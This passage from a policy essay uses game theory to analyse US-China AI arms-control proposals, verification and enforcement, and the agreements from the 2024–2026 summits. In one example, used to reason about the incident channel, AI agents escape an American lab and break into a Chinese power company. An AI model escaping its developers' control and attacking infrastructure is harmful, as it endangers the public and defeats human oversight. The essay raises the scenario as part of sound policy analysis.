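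Those figures assume that a cheater has as many chips as a normal full-speed program, but joint control of the chips would leave it with fewer. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, supporters of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimate that a secret program would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. With that estimate, Gan's equations give a secret program about 20 months to make six months of normal progress, even if its hidden stock of chips grew as fast as everyone else's.

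Pooling knowledge therefore gives a cheater a better start, but tight control of chips can more than make up for it. The riskiest version would be a joint project in which each country kept its chips at home under its own guard, because a government could seize them and use everything it had learned. It could not do so secretly, so its rival would at least know when to respond.

Better algorithms could weaken this protection. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considers a case in which American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories and someone discovers an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret with few chips.

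Pooling reduces the incentive to cheat, a benefit that a comparison of head starts leaves out. If both countries receive the results, each gains less by finishing first. Each can also see the other's safety research and copy what works.

### Three ways to punish a cheater

Gan's penalty, a return to racing, is mild. If a cheater who was caught received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, rather than 32%. The response window could then shrink to about 4.4 months, a length it does not reach until around month 30. Three recent proposals contain harsher penalties.

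| Proposal | How a breach comes to light | Strongest response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Joint audits of nearly all chips | Each country can destroy the other's computing power | No clear procedure for smaller disputes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Sabotage or military strikes | The United States and China can each veto an inspection |
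| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each country's own intelligence | Sabotage or military strikes | A country may miss a dangerous project or misread a harmless one |

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centers that both could audit. They would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and go further only once they knew how to keep more capable systems safe. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's computing power but would have to expect the same in return.

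*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the gap between ordinary complaints and that last resort. In one episode of the scenario, regulators in the two countries disagree about a new kind of AI that keeps learning while in use, and the two presidents settle the dispute by bargaining and making threats. The critique argues that governments sign agreements to replace such contests of strength with rules. It also compares the plan unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. If one country's economy depended less on AI than the other's, its government might also destroy both countries' computing power to gain an advantage.

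One of the scenario's authors replied that transparency and a shared deterrent would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true once the arrangement exists, but the critique makes a stronger point about whether governments would agree to it. A government might reasonably refuse to expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would handle a disagreement.

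The MIRI draft sets out a much more detailed procedure. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a banned project may use cyberattacks or military force against the project. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate if the attack is necessary and proportionate.

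But the council acts only by consensus. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, China could refuse, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint about its biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. A council of two cannot use that rule, but it could make inspections automatic up to the draft's limit of 20 a year in each country. Otherwise, enforcement between the two main parties would depend on their spies and the threat of force.

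Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on the threat of sabotage from the beginning. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers or their power supply among the possible methods. The deterrent needs no treaty, so a government can threaten sabotage without anyone's consent, even while negotiations are failing.

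The threat of sabotage provides little assurance, because a country that holds back has no agreed way to prove it and its rival has to guess from intelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than supporters of deterrence by sabotage acknowledge. A secret breakthrough in algorithms might leave no sign visible to satellites, while an ordinary new data center might look like a bid for dominance. The threat of sabotage is therefore better suited to backing up inspections than to replacing them.

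### When inspections endanger security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that assures one country can threaten the security of another. Inspectors who confirm that a data center complies with the rules also learn where it is and how to attack it. If they see training methods, they may take home ideas that help their own country catch up.

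Gan's monitoring costs cover only resources, not lost secrets or greater vulnerability. The same game can give a rough idea of their effect. Cooperation is possible at the start of the pause only if a unit of monitoring costs each country no more than 47, and the baseline is 27. If lost secrets and greater vulnerability added more than 20, no level of monitoring would be both strong enough to deter cheating and acceptable to both sides.

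Chatham House doubts that China could accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. The second objection is weaker than the first because American law cannot make Chinese companies slow down, which is the main reason to want a treaty. Chatham House also notes that international institutions lack the power to enforce rules, and it expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, if at all.

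McBride and Thierer (2025) are more hostile to the idea in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that countries break their commitments when their security is at stake, and that a treaty would restrain the United States while authoritarian rivals ignored it. The Soviet biological weapons program supports their view of treaties that nobody can check, but it is a weaker argument against a treaty that lets the United States resume development as soon as it discovers a breach. Their objection to verification is harder to answer. Like Zheng Lefeng, they contrast AI with scarce nuclear materials. They add that training advanced AI is getting cheaper, and they think governments are very unlikely to grant inspectors the deep access to models and code they would need.

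Technology could ease this problem if it let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the information behind it. For example, a hardware guarantee might report only that a training run stayed below the limit. This would protect training methods but not the data center's location. By contrast, Plan A deliberately makes each country's chips easy to attack, to deter both from cheating.

The access a treaty requires also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a country mainly needs enough evidence of its rival's restraint to keep holding back. Chip counts, electricity use and visits to data centers might provide that evidence without exposing any model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country looks for ways to cheat that such checks would miss, and governments need evidence strong enough to justify a penalty. They would probably have to examine training records, and Chatham House thinks China cannot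 accept that kind of access.

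## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Since 2024, the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and officials have announced a plan against non-state misuse of AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an understanding on military AI. Nothing the two countries have agreed on AI requires either to open a data center or a training record to the other. If countries need enforcement only where restraint leaves them exposed, governments would likely start with precautions like these, which each would keep anyway, and agree to slow down last, if at all.

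The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, but it achieved little, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. The United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

### Human control of nuclear launch

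In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and both governments' accounts of the meeting affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is not a treaty and includes no checks on compliance. It also doesn't define human control, so a president who took two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation to launch would arguably satisfy it.

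It also changed little for the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. American officials had urged China and Russia in 2024 to make a similar commitment.

A country would probably keep humans in charge of nuclear launches even if its rival did not. An automated system might launch by mistake and bring retaliation on its own country, whether or not the rival had automated its weapons. Suppose automation added a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a mistaken launch and removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a surprise attack. If the two disasters were equally bad, automation would add ten times as much risk as it removed. These numbers are invented, but they show why nuclear launch control looks like a harmony game.

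The exception is a country that fears losing its leaders and its weapons before anyone can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch authority if an attack killed the leadership, but it still left the final step to officers in a bunker. Countries with missile submarines that can survive an attack have much less reason to automate that step too. So MacCarthy and Schonander seem right that each government favored the 2024 policy for its own reasons.

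### The Beijing plan on non-state actors

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, while banks were rushing to fix software flaws that Claude Mythos had exposed. Citing an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models.

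"Protocol" here seems to have meant a plan to compare methods, not a treaty. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), the two sides signed nothing on guardrails. Sheehan reports that they agreed to establish a government dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent still spoke of exchanging testing practices as something he expected as late as November 10.

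Best practices for models that companies host on their own servers mostly fit the harmony game. But Semafor quotes Bessent as wanting to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." Taken literally, that would rule out publishing the weights of the strongest models, a major concession for China, whose AI companies rely heavily on open models to win users abroad. Bessent may have meant only a minor precaution, and neither government has published anything suggesting that China agreed to withhold those weights.

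### The incident channel

The two governments announced more concrete steps after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for SI incidents. SI stands for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports almost the same terms but uses "AI" instead of "SI."

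The two sides agree on what they announced, but they announced very little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes the original US proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, which could cover a very wide range of incidents. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific, requiring each to notify the other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

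A channel is useful to a country only if its rival answers. By the two-question test, this makes it a stag hunt, but it requires very little trust. If staffing the channel costs each country 1 and a working channel is worth 20 to each, a country should staff it if it sees at least a 5% chance that the other will too.

Using the channel is harder than setting it up. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into a Chinese power company. If China mistakes this for an attack by the US government, it may retaliate. Say the chance of retaliation is 10% without a warning and 2% with one, and retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm. A warning then prevents 8 units of expected harm, so the United States should send it unless the embarrassment and lost secrets would do more harm than that. If the agents never leave the laboratory, China has nothing to misread,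 and a warning would only embarrass the United States.

The two governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that cross the border, but much less likely to report near misses at home, although near misses might reveal more about how close a developer is to losing control. Companies can fill part of this gap by publishing accounts of their own incidents. OpenAI did so for its September incident, so Chinese officials could read about it without a hotline.

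Political anger can also stop governments from using a channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries may help. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced this plan, citing a one-page Chinese statement with few details.

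### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump called them "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety.

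The official Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) report Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also report that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. But the agreement they report is an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

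A day later Bessent described a further agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him stating it in more than one way. He first said broadly that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He then said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A drone that chose its own targets during an operation a general had ordered would break the first rule but not the second.

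The Chinese account does not mention military decisions either. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement of the agreement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing in 2024, so the omission is a reason to treat the military agreement as much weaker than the nuclear one, although China may have accepted Bessent's version and left it out of its account.

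### Which game is military AI?

The difference between Bessent's two versions matters because they may describe different games. Suppose that two evenly matched forces might fight, that victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, and that a force that lets AI make its decisions wins 70% of the time against one that waits for human approval. Each automated force also adds a risk of accidental escalation that costs *both* countries 15. One country's payoffs are:

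| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps humans in charge | 50 | 15 |
| It automates | **55** | **20** |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because automation is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both countries would prefer 50 to 20. If each automated force lowered both countries' payoffs by 25 instead, the top row would be 50 and 5 and the bottom row 45 and 0. Keeping humans in charge would then be better in either column, as in a harmony game. This holds whenever the reduction is greater than 20, the amount a country gains from the extra speed.

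Speed matters a lot in missile defense or a battle between drone swarms, where a few seconds can decide the result. It matters much less when a government decides whether to start a war, and a mistake there would do far more harm. The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding is therefore much like the nuclear statement, in that each government would probably follow it anyway. Under the broad version, both militaries would have to give up an advantage in combat.

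Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition." That is plausible for major operations but not for every military decision. The broad rule would also be extremely hard to verify, because outside observers would struggle to distinguish an officer who thinks about each target from one who approves it after a glance, and a software update could remove the officer altogether.

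### No limit on the pace of development

| Measure | Form | Announced checks | Likely game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Matching statements | None | Harmony game |
| Protection against non-state misuse | Plan described by a US official | None | Harmony game for hosted models; harder for open weights |
| Incident channel | Separate statements with similar wording | None | Stag hunt that needs little trust |
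| Human control of military AI | Oral account by a US official | None | Harmony game for starting wars; prisoner's dilemma in fast combat |

None of these measures slows the development of more capable AI. The planned exchange of testing methods comes closest, because better tests might persuade a government to delay a dangerous model. That government would still make the decision itself. The undefined "guardrails" could include a limit on the pace of development, though Trump's other statements make that unlikely. Before the September summit, he wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same way, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

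Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of ensuring that AI development "is always under human control." Xi was acknowledging the danger of losing control. But his phrase doesn't specify what either country should give up to prevent it, so a government could endorse the phrase and still train its next model as fast as possible.

US chip controls slow China down, but they are a way of competing in the AI race rather than part of an agreement to restrain it. The United States tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including for data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. China opposes the controls and has made loosening them a priority in the talks.

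### Parallel action or negotiation

Since the Beijing summit, specialists have argued over what the talks should achieve. Sheehan, who favors "AI safety in parallel," would use them to exchange safety methods. He accepts that a safety technique can also make a model more capable, so he would weigh the two gains. He thinks a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. He also wants American officials to learn from China's system of registering and testing models, which he thinks did not dramatically slow innovation.

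He thinks the exchanges don't require trust. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but detailed conversation can show whether those officials have thought hard about it. The Americans can combine that with what they know of China's interests to predict what China will do. MacCarthy and Schonander favor a similar approach.

Singer would narrow the talks to testing models for extreme risks, which he compares to crash tests for cars. He sees more common ground than in 2024, partly because Shanghai AI Lab has since run its own tests for these risks, and an Anthropic cofounder found the results similar to his company's. Singer would strictly limit what each side reveals. Each side could explain how it organizes a "red team," a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not which prompts extract sensitive data or what specialist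 biology knowledge it used.

Others want governments to commit themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could meet the resulting demands most easily, which gives Anthropic a commercial interest in them. Jeffrey Prescott wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that history might remember that month's summit as "a fatal blunder" that put ceremony before action.

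Much of this disagreement is about feasibility. Sheehan doesn't claim parallel action could stop a race, and he thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Knowing more about each other's precautions could be enough for the two countries in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The sharper dispute is over "chips for safety," a deal in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safeguards. Sheehan and Singer both reject it. Sheehan argues that safety takes a sustained desire to solve hard problems, and that a government that sees safety work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The two-question test supports him on misuse. A country that benefits from its own safeguards doesn't need to be offered chips for them, and the offer gives it a reason to delay them until the export controls are relaxed.

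A limit on the speed of AI development is different because each country would be giving up something it wants. Compensation might then be necessary, as it was for poorer countries under the Montreal Protocol. But compensating China with chips would be awkward, because they would help it catch up faster if the agreement collapsed and so leave the United States less time to respond to cheating.

Chinese views vary as well. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the Beijing summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. But Asia Times found Chinese state media and commentators suspicious of the talks. They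 thought the United States had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected tighter controls to follow.

Bessent had made the reverse argument in May, saying that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China were leading. When each side reads the other's willingness to talk as weakness, it can easily read an offer of restraint as a sign that the other expects to lose.

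### What good compliance would prove

If both governments keep humans in charge of nuclear launch for the next ten years and answer every call on the incident channel, that still won't show that they can be trusted to keep a promise to slow AI development. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, explains what is wrong with this inference.

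Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that many treaties are easy to obey because they require little. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because countries obey most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. They call an agreement **deep** if it makes countries act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper agreement can bring larger benefits, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also increases what a country gains by cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment to hold.

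The RAND model's prizes, 100 for building AGI first and 20 for coming second, can illustrate this. If secretly skipping a short test raised a country's chance of coming first by one percentage point, its expected gain would be 0.8. If secretly ignoring a long pause raised that chance by 20 points, its expected gain would be 16. With a 50% chance of detection, and leaving aside the shared danger of a race, the penalty would have to exceed 1.6 to deter skipping the test and 32 to deter ignoring the pause. A country that never skipped a short test would therefore have given its rival almost no evidence about how it would behave during a long pause.

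By this standard, the 2024 nuclear statement is extremely shallow, at least for the United States, which had already adopted the policy. The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding is hardly deeper. Even perfect compliance with both would be weak evidence about whether the two countries would keep to a pause in AI development, and outsiders could not confirm compliance with either one.

In trade, for example, governments added enforcement as they asked more of each other. When they created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they extended trade rules to services and intellectual property and stopped a losing country from blocking a ruling by itself.

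Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument applies only where countries gain by cheating. If the AI race is a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, even a deep agreement might hold without penalties, provided each side could see the other complying. The shallow agreements of 2024 to 2026 cannot show whether the race is a stag hunt.

### Other explanations for the record

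The record is consistent with the idea that restraint in a race needs enforcement while protection against misuse does not. But it is a weak test, because there are only four cases and it is easy to classify a measure as undemanding once governments have agreed to it. A failed negotiation over a speed limit, in which both sides wanted the limit but could not agree on inspections, would be much better evidence, but none of the summit accounts describes one.

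Trade bargaining could explain much of the same pattern. In September the AI channel was one of many items the governments discussed, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years. Leaders who want a friendly summit have reason to add AI promises that require nothing of them. Liu similarly argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that both governments benefited from ambiguity in May, when Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine.

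The Shenzhen talks are weak evidence that AI promises do more than make trade deals look better. If that were their only purpose, we would expect fewer of them when trade talks stall. Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but named no specific results, and he still presented the military understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. However, a government with little to show on trade might be especially keen to announce something on AI.

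Distrust over export controls is a stronger rival explanation because it accounts for why the two countries haven't agreed to limit the speed of AI development. China is behind in computing power and believes that the United States wants to keep it there. It could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown would make the American lead permanent, even if it would gladly slow down alongside an equal. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July, raised a similar worry at the Security Council, warning against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology." On this account, the obstacle is the unequal starting point, which inspections alone wouldn't remove.

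The Trump administration's dislike of regulation may matter just as much. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he has also resisted strict domestic rules, which don't depend on a rival's compliance. A president who thinks the benefits of speed outweigh the dangers would refuse a limit even if China were certain to comply. The situation would then be a deadlock, and better verification would not help.

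It may also be too early. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then, satellites let each count the other's launchers. The US-China AI dialogue is only months old. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled. If those talks go badly but the incident channel keeps working, trade bargaining will seem a less convincing explanation for the channel.
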